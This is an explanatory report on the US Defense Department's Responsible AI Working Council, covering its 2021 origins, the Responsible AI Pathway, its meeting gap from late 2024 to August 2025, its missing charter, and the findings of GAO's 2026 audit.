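# The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, Its 2024–2025 Gap in Meetings and Its Missing Charter

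## What is the Responsible AI Working Council, and why was it created?

The Responsible AI Working Council coordinates work on Responsible AI between the US Department of Defense's (DOD) artificial intelligence office and the rest of the department. Responsible AI is DOD's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit by the news blog Bot Mutiny, GAO also found that the council still had no charter, the approved document that would set its purpose, authority, members, duties and meeting schedule.

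The Department of Defense (DOD), also known as the Pentagon and called the Department of War by the present administration, uses AI for fighting and for office work. Maven, a flagship project that dates from 2017, detects objects in imagery and video so that military commands can find them quickly. In February 2026 officials put the number of AI use cases, meaning specific situations in which someone uses AI, at 378 across the department. They thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Many offices build, buy and run these systems, and the council is where they are supposed to exchange information.

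### GAO, CDAO and JAIC

GAO can recommend changes to an agency but cannot order them. It keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed that the agency acted. For example, DOD agreed with an earlier recommendation about its AI strategy and issued a new strategy in November 2023. GAO then compared that strategy with the characteristics of a comprehensive one and marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented".

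In a report accompanying a defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2025, senators asked GAO to review how DOD was carrying out and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. GAO published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, so the council's entire gap in meetings fell within it.

The AI office is the CDAO. The letters stand for Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, and GAO uses them for both the officer and the officer's staff. The CDAO leads DOD's policy on AI, issues strategic guidance and provides services such as training. Three units in the office work on Responsible AI:

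- The Responsible AI Division is a small staff that supports Responsible AI across the department. CDAO officials told GAO that its job was to speed up adoption by building trust, through assessment, testing and monitoring, while clearing away policy obstacles.
- The Policy Branch plans to write new AI policy and adjust the old. It runs "sandboxes", joint exercises with other agencies in which officials hold real use cases up against existing policy and look for gaps and risks.
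- The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to gather lessons from around the department and pass them on, which overlaps a good deal with what the council is for.

When the council was created in 2021, its parent office was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which coordinated Responsible AI. About a year later, in 2022, DOD disestablished JAIC, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) succeeded it as the council's parent office. Under December 2021 guidance, the CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025, DOD moved the CDAO down a level, to report to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

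### Five principles and six tenets

DOD adopted five ethical principles for AI on 21 February 2020. In plain words they are:

- Responsible: people exercise judgment and care over AI, and remain answerable for how they develop and use it.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- Traceable: the staff concerned understand how a system works, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
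- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended consequences and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

The five principles cover DOD's AI at any scale, including autonomous systems, but they are very general. They don't specify which tests a program manager should run, and they contain no clauses that a contracting officer could put in a contract.

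Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, took up that problem in a Department of Defense memorandum (2021), *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, which also created the council. Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and added six areas of work, called "foundational tenets". A year later, the department's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), usually called the Pathway, broke the tenets down into 64 unevenly distributed tasks, known as lines of effort.

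| Tenet | In plain words | Lines of effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Rules for AI, and people with the job of overseeing it, in each part of DOD and across the whole | 16 |
| Warfighter trust | Training for users, with testing and monitoring that give them grounds to rely on a system | 10 |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and guidance for managing risk while DOD develops, buys and uses a system | 9 |
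| Requirements validation | Responsible AI written into the formal statements of what a new system must do | 4 |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with allies, other agencies, universities and industry | 12 |
| AI workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people who understand Responsible AI | 13 |

In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said the tenets come from a memorandum and are "not a department instruction", though the people building AI tools at the Pentagon understood them to be important. Because an official who neglects a tenet is not breaking an instruction, adherence depends a lot on persuasion, example and shared method. This makes a forum more useful than it would be if DOD had a detailed rulebook to enforce.

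### Who writes the guidance and who carries it out

CDAO officials told GAO that DOD takes a federated and collaborative approach. In practice, the CDAO writes the department-wide guidance and the components carry it out. A component is a main part of DOD, such as a military service, a combatant command (a headquarters that directs forces in a region or for a function), the Joint Staff or a defense agency. Under the Pathway, the components must also find the people and resources for their share of the work.

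Two of the lines of effort help show why the CDAO and the components need a forum. Under one, the CDAO develops measures of how far the department has adopted Responsible AI. Under the other, each component develops its own measures, drawing on the CDAO's. If the CDAO's measures come late, or make no sense for a submarine program or an intelligence agency, the component's measures will be worse, and the CDAO will find out only if someone from the component tells it.

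Risk assessment works similarly. The CDAO gives guidance on when developers should use its risk tools, based on how mature the technology is, how sensitive the project is and how much could go wrong. But the components' own Responsible AI officials assess these factors, so two components could rate similar systems differently under the same guidance without knowing it.

At least once a year, each component is also supposed to send the CDAO its exemplary use cases, along with best practices, how systems failed, and what people did to reduce the risk. The CDAO keeps these in a shared central repository.

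Some of this, such as annual reporting, could be handled by email. But written reports work poorly for problems that no one has foreseen or that another component has already solved, because every report goes up to the CDAO and none goes to other components. The Pathway, which the council prepared, notes that many of its lines of effort cut across offices and would need input from the whole department. A repository also cannot resolve issues, and GAO's recommendation describes the council as a collaborative forum for both discussing and resolving Responsible AI issues.

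### The memorandum of 26 May 2021

Hicks sent the memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the directors of the defense agencies and field activities. It gave the director of JAIC four tasks to coordinate through the new council.

The first was to set the council up. Its membership list has 16 entries:

- the military departments, the Joint Staff and US Special Operations Command
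- six offices of under secretaries of defense: Acquisition and Sustainment, Comptroller, Intelligence and Security, Policy, Personnel and Readiness, and Research and Engineering
- the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation
- the General Counsel, the Inspector General, and the division for privacy, civil liberties and transparency
- the Chief Data Officer and the Chief Information Officer

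"Military departments" is one entry covering the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, so a full meeting would have had more than 16 people. The list leans toward headquarters. It includes only one combatant command, Special Operations Command, and no defense agencies, although Hicks addressed the memorandum to all of the agencies. JAIC could admit other components, and may well have. Still, four of the ten components that GAO later surveyed about their AI projects had no entry of their own in 2021: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Cyber Command.

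Hicks set up the council as a working body, with decisions to be made above it. Each representative had to be an O-6 (a colonel or Navy captain) or a civilian of equivalent grade. People at that level usually know the programs in some detail and can speak for their office, but they would normally need approval from a general, an admiral or a senior civilian before committing it to anything expensive.

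The second task was to write the Pathway, a plan of practical actions with timelines and, where they applied, metrics. The third concerned the workforce: the council had to work out which skills the department needed, and how to build both a cadre of Responsible AI experts and a wider workforce with a basic grasp of the subject. For the fourth, the council had to recommend how to bring Responsible AI into the way DOD buys AI, including its checks on risk in the supply chain. Hicks set most of the deadlines in days from signature, which gives these dates:

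| What was due | Deadline in the memorandum | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names of the representatives | 14 days after signature | 9 June 2021 |
| Training of the representatives by JAIC | 30 days after their naming | 9 July 2021 at the latest |
| Initial Pathway | 90 days after signature | 24 August 2021 |
| Report on acquisition | 120 days after signature | 23 September 2021 |
| Presentation on the workforce to the Deputy's Workforce Council | Fixed date | 1 October 2021 |
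| Final Pathway | 150 days after signature | 23 October 2021 |

This was a tight schedule for part-time members who first had to take a training course. If JAIC used all the time it had for training, the council would have had about six and a half weeks left to write a first draft of a department-wide plan.

The council missed its main deadline. CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022) announced Hicks's signature on 22 June 2022, eight months after the final version was due. Hicks had allowed 150 days for the work, but it took about 390. The CDAO replaced the JAIC, the office coordinating the work, during the same months, which may account for part of the delay.

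Hicks called the council an "initial" working body and said little about how it should run; she did not specify, for instance, how often it should meet. She left the council to work out its own future in the Pathway, which had to include "the future role of the Working Council".

### What the Pathway says about the council

In the Pathway, the council wrote that it would become a "permanent working group" once the department had chartered the CDAO and its governing processes. Bot Mutiny describes the council as a permanent body from May 2021, which conflates two documents. Hicks set it up as an initial body in 2021, and the plan to make it permanent came with the Pathway in 2022.

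The same paragraph places the council in a chain of reporting. The Responsible AI leads are at the bottom. Each member organization had to designate or hire these officials to carry out the Pathway in its own part of the department. They report to the council on their progress and on any obstacles they need someone else to remove. The next level up is the CDAO's governing council, a body at the level of four-star generals and admirals that oversees all of DOD's data, analytics and AI. Matters can go from there to the Deputy Secretary when necessary.

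For example, an Air Force lead who could not get test data from another component would bring the problem to the working council. If the colonels and their civilian counterparts could not settle it, the governing council could. In this design, the working council is the only regular way for a problem in one component to reach people with the authority to make another component act on it. A lead could presumably also call the CDAO, and some probably did, but a call would not put the problem before the other components.

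The council also set itself three tasks. It should update its membership to reflect the newly designated leads, help the CDAO report on progress across the department, and "formalize its role through a charter as approved by the CDAO". The charter that GAO found missing in 2026 was thus the council's own idea, and the Deputy Secretary signed the plan that included it. However, the Pathway sets no date for these tasks and uses the weaker "should" for them, where other parts of the document use "will".

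The charter is not among the 64 lines of effort either, and this may matter more than the wording. Each line of effort is assigned to a named office, and the CDAO tracks which are complete (29 were not, as of April 2026). A task outside the list has no office assigned to it in this way. The council as a body is responsible for none of the 64. Its members as a group are responsible for only one, which requires their organizations to designate or hire the leads and give them adequate authority, staff and resources. The CDAO has sole or shared responsibility for about 45, and the components' leads are responsible for many of the rest.

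Two of the leads' tasks would have given the council much of its work. Within six months of the Pathway's approval, or by about the end of 2022, the leads had to report to the CDAO any significant barriers, including missing hardware, software or other infrastructure, and then update that report every year. They also had to find ways for users and developers to raise concerns about how DOD was applying the ethical principles.

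The Pathway also includes lines of effort on acquisition and the workforce, the subjects of the 2021 memorandum's other two tasks. The CDAO and two of the under secretaries' offices were to assemble an acquisition toolkit with standard contract language. It would include clauses allowing the government to test a vendor's AI independently and requiring an immediate remedy if the department could not use the product in keeping with its ethical principles. Several offices were to find a way to track who in the department had AI expertise. This work involves lawyers, buyers, testers and personnel officials, and the 2021 membership list included a seat for each of them.

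Another line of effort in the Pathway bears on the council's membership. It required the CDAO to identify gaps in DOD components' and the intelligence community's participation in the governance bodies it leads, and to plan how to recruit and keep new members. This suggests that officials already thought some of the right people were missing.

### The council's work from 2022 to late 2024

Diane Staheli came from MIT to become the CDAO's chief of Responsible AI a few weeks before the office held its first symposium in June 2022. According to *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, a December 2022 CDAO profile, she saw the Pathway through to publication while planning how to carry it out, expanding the team and getting to know the people working on Responsible AI elsewhere in DOD.

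The governing council formed at about the same time, with Craig Martell, the first CDAO, as chair. DefenseScoop reported that the new office had inherited more than 20 working groups and other forums on data and AI from JAIC and the other organizations that DOD merged into it. Margaret Palmieri, Martell's deputy, said the office chose to simplify by bringing them all under one council, where it could hear from the rest of the department before taking a matter to the Deputy Secretary. This gave the Responsible AI Working Council the senior audience that the Pathway had promised it, but it also made Responsible AI one of many subjects on the governing council's agenda.

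The members completed their one line of effort, which was to name or hire Responsible AI leads. CDAO officials told GAO that it was among the first to be completed. With the leads in place, the council had the people it needed for the role set out in the Pathway. In 2023 a resourcing memorandum authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Under the department's new data and AI strategy, issued that November, components were to proceed based on their missions, the law and their own assessment of their maturity. Components moving at different speeds have more to learn from one another, so the strategy, if anything, strengthened the case for regular meetings. It is less clear what the council discussed in these years or how often it met.

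The Pathway had tied the council's permanent status to the chartering of the CDAO and its governing processes, but two years later that groundwork was still incomplete. In November 2024, the DoD Inspector General, whose office had a seat on the council under the 2021 memorandum, reported that two of the CDAO's foundational documents, a directive and an instruction, had still been drafts that June, so the rest of the department lacked a clear definition of the CDAO's roles and responsibilities. The Inspector General recommended, among other things, that the CDAO finish a plan showing how its governing council and the components would work together. By the time these findings came out, the council had stopped meeting or was about to. The CDAO did eventually receive a chartering directive, which GAO cites in its 2026 report.

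## Why did the council not meet from late 2024 to August 2025?

CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority. Bot Mutiny mentions a toolkit for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code), and EconoTimes adds a government-wide effort on managing the risks of AI. This work explains the gap in autumn 2024 fairly well, because one small team probably had both jobs at once. It explains the gap in 2025 less well, because the CDAO released the toolkit in December 2024 and the council did not meet again for about eight months.

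GAO dates the start of the gap only to "late 2024" and the restart only to August 2025, so the gap lasted somewhere between seven and eleven months. These are the main events around it:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024 | GAO begins its audit |
| 24 October 2024 | President Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI |
| 29 October 2024 | The CDAO holds a public forum on Responsible AI, and co-leads a department-wide meeting on the new memorandum |
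| Late 2024 | The council stops meeting |
| 14 November 2024 | The DoD Inspector General publishes an evaluation of the CDAO's governance |
| 11 December 2024 | The CDAO releases the generative AI toolkit |
| 20 January 2025 | The Trump administration takes office |
| Early April 2025 | The White House revises its policies on how agencies use and buy AI |
| 12 June to 14 August 2025 | GAO surveys ten components |
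| August 2025 | DOD moves the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the council resumes |

CDAO officials supplied both the dates of the gap and the reasons for it. The dates are probably right, because GAO wrote that the officials "acknowledged" the gap, and officials are unlikely to invent a lapse of their own. The reasons need more checking, because the officials have an incentive to attribute the lapse to other important work.

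### The generative AI toolkit

The CDAO already had a voluntary toolkit for AI in general, which it released in November 2023. Its core is an assessment called SHIELD, which takes a project through six steps in order, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, said in DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House's new rules* (2024) that developers can already find plenty of resources for spotting bias or judging whether a dataset suits their goal. He said the toolkit combines those resources so that a developer has a body of evidence to show the officials who approve the system.

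The generative AI version of the toolkit applies the same method to newer systems. The CDAO had earlier sent the components a memorandum, known as Guidelines and Guardrails, on how to deal with the risks of generative AI. The toolkit turns that memorandum into specific assessments, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the announcement of its public launch on 11 December 2024. A project leader answers questions about each stage of a product's life, some of them new and some adapted from the 2023 toolkit. The toolkit also includes 33 additional tools for risks specific to generative AI. A prescreening guide helps users decide whether generative AI is the right technology for their need.

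The announcement credits the CDAO and names no authors. But the new toolkit shares its structure and much of its content with the old one, and Matthew Johnson, who ran the Responsible AI Division, was the old toolkit's chief architect. DefenseScoop reported that Johnson's team was still refining the toolkits in October 2024.

The CDAO had reason to want the toolkit out before components began getting more generative AI at a faster pace. In 2023 the Pentagon had created Task Force Lima to deal with the sudden spread of generative AI. In December 2024 it disbanded the task force and announced an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to speed up the military's adoption of the technology, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported.

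### The government-wide effort on AI risk

EconoTimes does not name the second piece of work. The best candidate is a working group on risk management under the Chief AI Officer Council, a White House body that brings together the AI chiefs of federal agencies. The timing and subject fit, and DOD helped lead the group. Nobody has publicly confirmed that this was what CDAO officials meant.

The group's work came from M-24-10, a memorandum in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for how agencies use AI. Agencies had to adopt minimum practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Kaeli Yuen, who leads AI products in a technology office at the Department of Veterans Affairs, said in GovCIO Media's *Responsible AI Development Requires Risk Management* that M-24-10 was not "very specific on how we measure those things". The National Institute of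 Standards and Technology, which publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, was working with the group to help agencies adapt that framework to their own needs.

CDAO wrote in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) that DOD co-chaired the group, which was producing a version of DOD's Responsible AI toolkit for other federal agencies. Turner told DefenseScoop that Johnson had been asked to help lead the group. It is unclear whether the group finished the federal version.

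The CDAO also had to apply the new rules inside DOD. It planned to verify by 10 January 2025 that its approach to complying with M-24-10 suited the way the department uses AI. It was building a list of AI use cases, writing department-wide guidance on the minimum practices and helping to work out how the rules applied to medical devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration. Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 added to this work. Turner counted 66 actions in the memorandum, its accompanying framework and its classified annex. The CDAO and the office of the Under Secretary for Policy were jointly coordinating DOD's share.

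The statement has no date, but it describes the national security memorandum as recent and the generative AI toolkit as forthcoming. The CDAO must therefore have written it between 24 October and 11 December 2024. In those weeks the office was finishing one toolkit, helping to produce another and working through two sets of White House instructions. The council stopped meeting at around the same time. It had no fixed schedule, so its meetings could easily have lapsed under that workload.

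### Do the dates fit?

The toolkit can explain only a small part of the gap. If the council stopped meeting on 1 October 2024, about the earliest date that "late 2024" could mean, and resumed on 1 August 2025, the gap lasted 304 days. The toolkit came out 71 days into that period, so less than a quarter of the gap came before its release. That share would be smaller if the council stopped or resumed later.

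Work on the generative AI toolkit may have continued after the launch. The CDAO promised regular updates and planned to merge the contents into the web application for the 2023 toolkit. In June 2026, the newest Responsible AI item on *Resources*, the CDAO's public list of documents, was still version 1.0 of the generative AI toolkit, from December 2024. This is only weak evidence that the updates stopped, because nothing on the list was newer than January 2025, and the office may have stopped maintaining the page.

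The dates of the government-wide work are harder to establish. If the effort was the risk management group, its task was to help agencies comply with M-24-10 and Biden's national security memorandum, both issued by an administration that left office on 20 January 2025. At the start of April, the White House revised its two policies on how agencies use and buy AI, according to FedTech's *Building Responsible AI for Agencies* (2025). In its new memorandum on AI use, OMB committed to convening and chairing an interagency council.

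Johnson's group may have continued under that council. If so, it could have taken up the division's time well into 2025. There was still some demand for the division's expertise. At the end of April, FedTech recommended DOD's toolkit to other agencies and described it as an influence on AI adoption across the government. But if the group ended with the Biden administration, neither of the two jobs explains why the Working Council did not meet that spring and summer.

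The officials may have had other reasons, since both press accounts give the two jobs as examples of competing priorities. Revised White House policies, for example, would have created new work for the CDAO. They would also have given the council something to discuss, because the components needed to know what had changed.

### Why the council in particular?

The CDAO continued to hold other meetings. In its late-2024 statement, it reported that it was regularly convening its governing council, the senior body above the working council. On 29 October it co-led the kickoff meeting on the national security memorandum, with representatives from across the department. Earlier that year it had run a working group on DOD's data and AI strategy. The Inspector General's evaluators found records of two sessions, on 28 March and 16 May 2024, attended by people from 44 DOD organizations.

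So the office could gather a large part of the department when it wanted to. A meeting of the Responsible AI council would have taken some preparation, but surely much less than writing a toolkit. This suggests that the council was a low priority for the CDAO and that a shortage of time only partly explains the gap. These other meetings may also have covered enough of the same topics that some officials missed the council less. But officials from four components later told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with.

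The council had also helped create the 2023 toolkit, according to Akin Gump, alongside the Responsible AI Division and experts from universities, industry and government. A second toolkit, for generative AI, could have been a reason to convene the members, who knew which generative AI systems their own organizations were trying to use. The CDAO's announcement of that toolkit does not mention the council. The division may have decided that it could adapt the existing toolkit faster on its own. That would have been sensible for a few months, but it would not explain why the council did not meet in the months after the launch.

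### How many people did the work?

The same people do appear to have had both jobs, at least at the top. The title page of Johnson and Hanna's slides, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024), lists Johnson as both acting chief of Responsible AI and chief architect of the toolkit in February 2024. Staheli, the chief in 2022, no longer held the post. By October Johnson was also helping to lead the federal working group.

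The division's duties were just as concentrated. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a webinar from one of DOD's technical information centers, describes the division as DOD's main technical adviser on Responsible AI as of August 2024. The division also oversaw the Pathway, coordinated the development of tools and guidance, and convened the components to develop and recommend best practices, a duty close to the council's purpose. The same people who had to meet deadlines for tools would also have had to organize council meetings.

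The number of staff the division had during the gap is less clear. Only three of its ten authorized positions were filled in February 2026, six months after the gap ended, which GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR was "a very small number of folks". The division may have had more people in late 2024 and lost them in 2025, or it may never have filled the other seven positions. GAO did not identify the seven vacancies, as Bureaucracy Times noted in *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), so it is also impossible to tell whether the missing staff would have organized meetings, written software or advised on ethics.

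CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies because the office was restructuring. That restructuring followed the August 2025 move, so it cannot explain any staff shortage during the gap in meetings.

A small staff probably made the council easier to neglect, because there was nobody to spare when the chief took on another task. But understaffing alone does not seem enough to explain the gap. The council resumed meeting in August 2025, and half a year later the division still had only three of its ten authorized positions filled. Unless several people left in between, a team of about that size restarted the meetings.

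### What the Inspector General found as the gap began

The council stopped meeting while the CDAO's authority was still partly undefined. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) describes how far the office had fallen behind on its basic documents. It covers work only up to June 2024, before the gap began, so it does not explain why the meetings stopped.

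The Deputy Secretary had wanted the chartering directive by 1 June 2022, so the draft was already two years late. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed across DOD and a staff shortage in the office that publishes such policies. An official from that office told the evaluators that the directive was "key" because everyone would then "understand the rules of the road".

Meanwhile, the CDAO and the department's Chief Information Officer disagreed about who was responsible for what. The Deputy Secretary had told the CDAO to create "digital infrastructure" for data and AI, while the Chief Information Officer was responsible for DOD's information systems. The two offices read "infrastructure" differently, and each worried that some of their responsibilities overlapped.

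The evaluators also found more than 60 authoritative documents that still gave responsibilities to the four organizations DOD had merged into the CDAO, including JAIC. The drafts of the directive and its instruction would have canceled or absorbed only six of them. The evaluators do not say whether the May 2021 memorandum that created the council was one of these documents, but it fits the description, since it told the director of JAIC to coordinate the council. CDAO officials clearly knew that they had inherited the council, but an outsider who checked the memorandum in late 2024 to see who had to call the next meeting would have found the job assigned to the director of JAIC, which no longer existed.

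Turner signed the CDAO's reply to the draft evaluation on 17 September 2024. The office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it objected to some of the findings. One dispute was over whether the CDAO could oversee the 2023 data and AI strategy without an approved implementation plan. The CDAO argued that the signed strategy already gave it the authority it needed, and that its implementation guidance did not require the same formal coordination and signature. It later gave the evaluators the finished guidance, so the DoD Inspector General closed that recommendation. The recommendation on the directive and the instruction stayed open.

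The CDAO also suggested different wording for one of the findings, proposing that DOD might not be using AI "uniformly across Components" because of the department's "organizationally siloed structure". The evaluators rejected the change because they had not gathered evidence on that point. Within about three months of making the suggestion, the CDAO had stopped convening the council, which was one of the bodies meant to work across those silos.

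The delays removed a source of pressure on the Responsible AI council to meet, but they did not prevent it from meeting. The Pathway had postponed the council's permanent status until the CDAO was chartered. That chartering was still unfinished, so the CDAO broke no rule by letting a few months pass without a meeting. The governing council kept meeting without a finished directive, and the Responsible AI council had met without one before.

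### New leaders, and the restart

The office was also about to change leaders. Craig Martell, the first CDAO, had left, and by December 2024 Breaking Defense was calling his successor, Radha Plumb, "outgoing". The next permanent head would be the third since 2022. A council that depends on the CDAO to convene it can easily stop meeting during such a change, because the outgoing head has little reason to start anything and the new one may first need to learn that the council exists.

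The change of administration probably mattered less to the members than to the CDAO. Most people at the members' level keep their jobs when a president leaves. The under secretaries above them did change, and some members may have waited to hear what their new superiors thought of Responsible AI. CDAO officials did not cite the transition in either press account of their explanation. It also cannot be the original cause if the council stopped meeting before the election or soon after it.

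In August 2025, the month the council resumed meeting, DOD moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office had a seat on the council under the 2021 memorandum. On 14 August, GAO closed its survey of ten components about their use of AI and the rules they followed.

Either the reorganization or the survey could have prompted the restart. Officials often review which bodies to keep after a reorganization. Auditors' questions can prompt a similar review, and the survey had been open since June, so components had been thinking about Responsible AI all summer. But the CDAO was still restructuring in February 2026, which might have been a reason to put meetings off. GAO's audit began in September 2024, before or just as the council stopped meeting, and did not keep the meetings going then. The exact date of the first meeting in August is not available, so the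 council may have resumed before the move or before the survey closed. Neither GAO nor the CDAO has publicly attributed the restart to either event.

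## What effect did the gap have on the rest of the Pentagon?

Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had Responsible AI problems that "would have benefited from collaboration", according to Bot Mutiny. These brief accounts are the most direct evidence that the gap had an effect. The department had also completed 35 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort just before the gap, and the count was still 35 in April 2026. But the council had been meeting again for about eight months by then, so the gap alone doesn't explain the delay well.

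### The Joint Staff and the Air Force

The Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told GAO that it had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. It does not command the military services, so it depends on their cooperation. At a council meeting, its representative could have raised a stalled task with every office concerned. During the gap, someone had to contact each office separately, and the usual route for taking a disagreement to the governing council was closed. It is unclear which tasks were affected, how long the trouble lasted, and whether it caused only extra emails or left tasks unfinished.

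While the Air Force was setting up the officials, boards and rules to oversee its AI systems, it had difficulty getting practices from other components that it could learn from. Nine of the ten components that GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, so at least eight besides the Air Force had started similar work and probably had something to offer. An Air Force colonel at a council meeting could have asked how the Navy or Special Operations Command had arranged theirs.

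The Pathway provided for a written alternative to the meetings, a shared repository of best practices and exemplary use cases. But the Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025) listed delays in creating "a common use case repository" among the CDAO's challenges for the year. If this was the same repository, as seems likely, the Air Force may have had nowhere to look up other components' practices while the meetings were suspended, though it could still have called the other services individually.

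The CDAO had also set up a department-wide "community of interest" for Responsible AI during fiscal year 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024. Such communities are usually loose networks of people who work on the same subject. This one could have helped the Air Force find examples, but it would have been less useful to the Joint Staff, which may have needed other offices to act. The Air Force's difficulty suggests the community did not fully replace the council even for sharing advice.

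Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes identifies the other two components or describes their problems.

### How GAO gathered its evidence

As part of its two-year audit, GAO surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025:

- the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps
- the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency
- Special Operations Command and Cyber Command

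Each component answered questions about one AI project, and the summaries of those projects include information up to March 2026. The respondents were officials involved in building the systems, according to NPR. They would have known their own projects well, but some may have had little to do with the council.

The Joint Staff was not among the ten surveyed, so its account must have come from another part of the audit, probably an interview or a written reply. The Air Force was surveyed, but its difficulty concerned governance across the whole service, so GAO may have heard about it separately too.

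So the four components are not four out of the ten surveyed. Without knowing how many components GAO asked about the gap, we can't tell whether most of them had problems or only a few did.

The survey covered ten projects, fewer than 3% of the Department of Defense's (DOD) 378 reported AI use cases. It reached eight of the 45 major components the department lists, counting the Marine Corps with the Navy and the Space Force with the Air Force. GAO called the survey nongeneralizable, which means its percentages don't show how common a problem is across DOD.

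The gap would also have had less effect on the four surveyed components that were not on the council's 2021 membership list, unless they had joined since.

GAO ran the survey in the last months of the gap, a good time to catch problems, but it did not run a matching one while the council was meeting regularly. Officials might have given much the same answers in early 2024.

It is also easy for an official to tell an auditor that more collaboration would have helped, especially when organizing it was another office's job. The Joint Staff and Air Force accounts are more convincing than a general complaint because each describes a specific difficulty with work the council was meant to support.

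### Survey answers that bear on coordination

NPR reported that officials told GAO they could apply Responsible AI better with more access to expertise on the department's guidelines, or to staff who knew them. Council members could have provided some of this by directing project teams to someone with the right experience, but so could a fully staffed Responsible AI Division. The officials' answer is therefore stronger evidence that project teams wanted help than that they wanted the council to meet.

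The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The survey also included two intelligence agencies, which handle a great deal of classified material and may have had the same problem or found a workaround. Council members could have asked them at a meeting, but could not have approved and installed the tools on classified networks by themselves.

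The Air Force reported a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of industry partners' proprietary models. Other components that buy commercial AI probably have the same problem, and a vendor is more likely to disclose information if several customers make the same request. The Pathway's acquisition toolkit was supposed to help with problems like this, but at the end of fiscal year 2024 the CDAO still listed developing it as work for the following year.

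Neither press account connects these problems to the gap. The Marine Corps and the Air Force might have had them even if the council had met every month.

Other answers suggest that the components could do a fair amount without the council. All ten had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to the project in question, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities in guidance. Some of this work may predate the gap, so the answers do not show how much the components did during it.

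### Progress on the 64 lines of effort

CDAO documentation showed that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, leaving 35 (55%) complete. DOD had set yearly targets for this measure. The target for fiscal year 2024 was 56%, according to the department's performance report. Bureaucracy Times reports the targets for the next two years from the department's Strategic Management Plan for fiscal year 2025.

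| Date | Target | Lines of effort needed to meet it | Lines of effort complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2024 (end of fiscal year 2024) | 56% | 36 | 35 |
| 30 September 2025 (end of fiscal year 2025) | 76% | 49 | – |
| April 2026 | – | – | 35 |
| 30 September 2026 (end of fiscal year 2026) | 84% | 54 | – |

The performance report gives the 2024 result as 54.69%, or 35 out of 64. The department missed its target by one line of effort, and the CDAO called the target "essentially met". The missing item was a board of advisors for the CDAO, which the office had put under review because its leadership and requirements had changed.

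The CDAO also argued that it had met the target because the Responsible AI Division and its partners had completed all the lines of effort they led. That claim probably covers only work due that year, since the acquisition toolkit was still unfinished. The completed work included adding Responsible AI principles to the department's planning guidance and starting trials of the 2023 toolkit.

To meet the next target, the department had to complete 14 more lines of effort in fiscal year 2025. That was a reasonable goal, since it required a slightly slower pace than the average of about 1.3 a month between the Pathway's approval in June 2022 and September 2024. But by April 2026 the total had not risen, and the department had to complete 19 within six months to meet the target for fiscal year 2026.

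Bureaucracy Times cautions that the April 2026 figure is a count at one point in time, not a formal year-end result. This matters mainly for the 2026 target, whose deadline had not yet passed. It makes little difference to the 2025 target, because any line of effort completed by September 2025 should still have been complete the following April.

### Did the gap cause the delay?

The gap covered most of fiscal year 2025, when the department was supposed to complete those 14 lines of effort. One of the CDAO's objectives for the year was "strengthening reporting and accountability from component RAI leads". The leads were supposed to report to the council, so the lack of meetings must have made this objective harder to achieve, and it could have slowed other work that needed several offices to agree.

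If the lack of meetings had been the main obstacle, however, the total should have started to rise after August 2025, but it had not risen by April 2026. Eight months may have been too short, since the lines of effort left after two years were probably the harder ones and the council may have needed time to find out where each stood. Even so, the lack of any increase suggests that something else was holding the work back.

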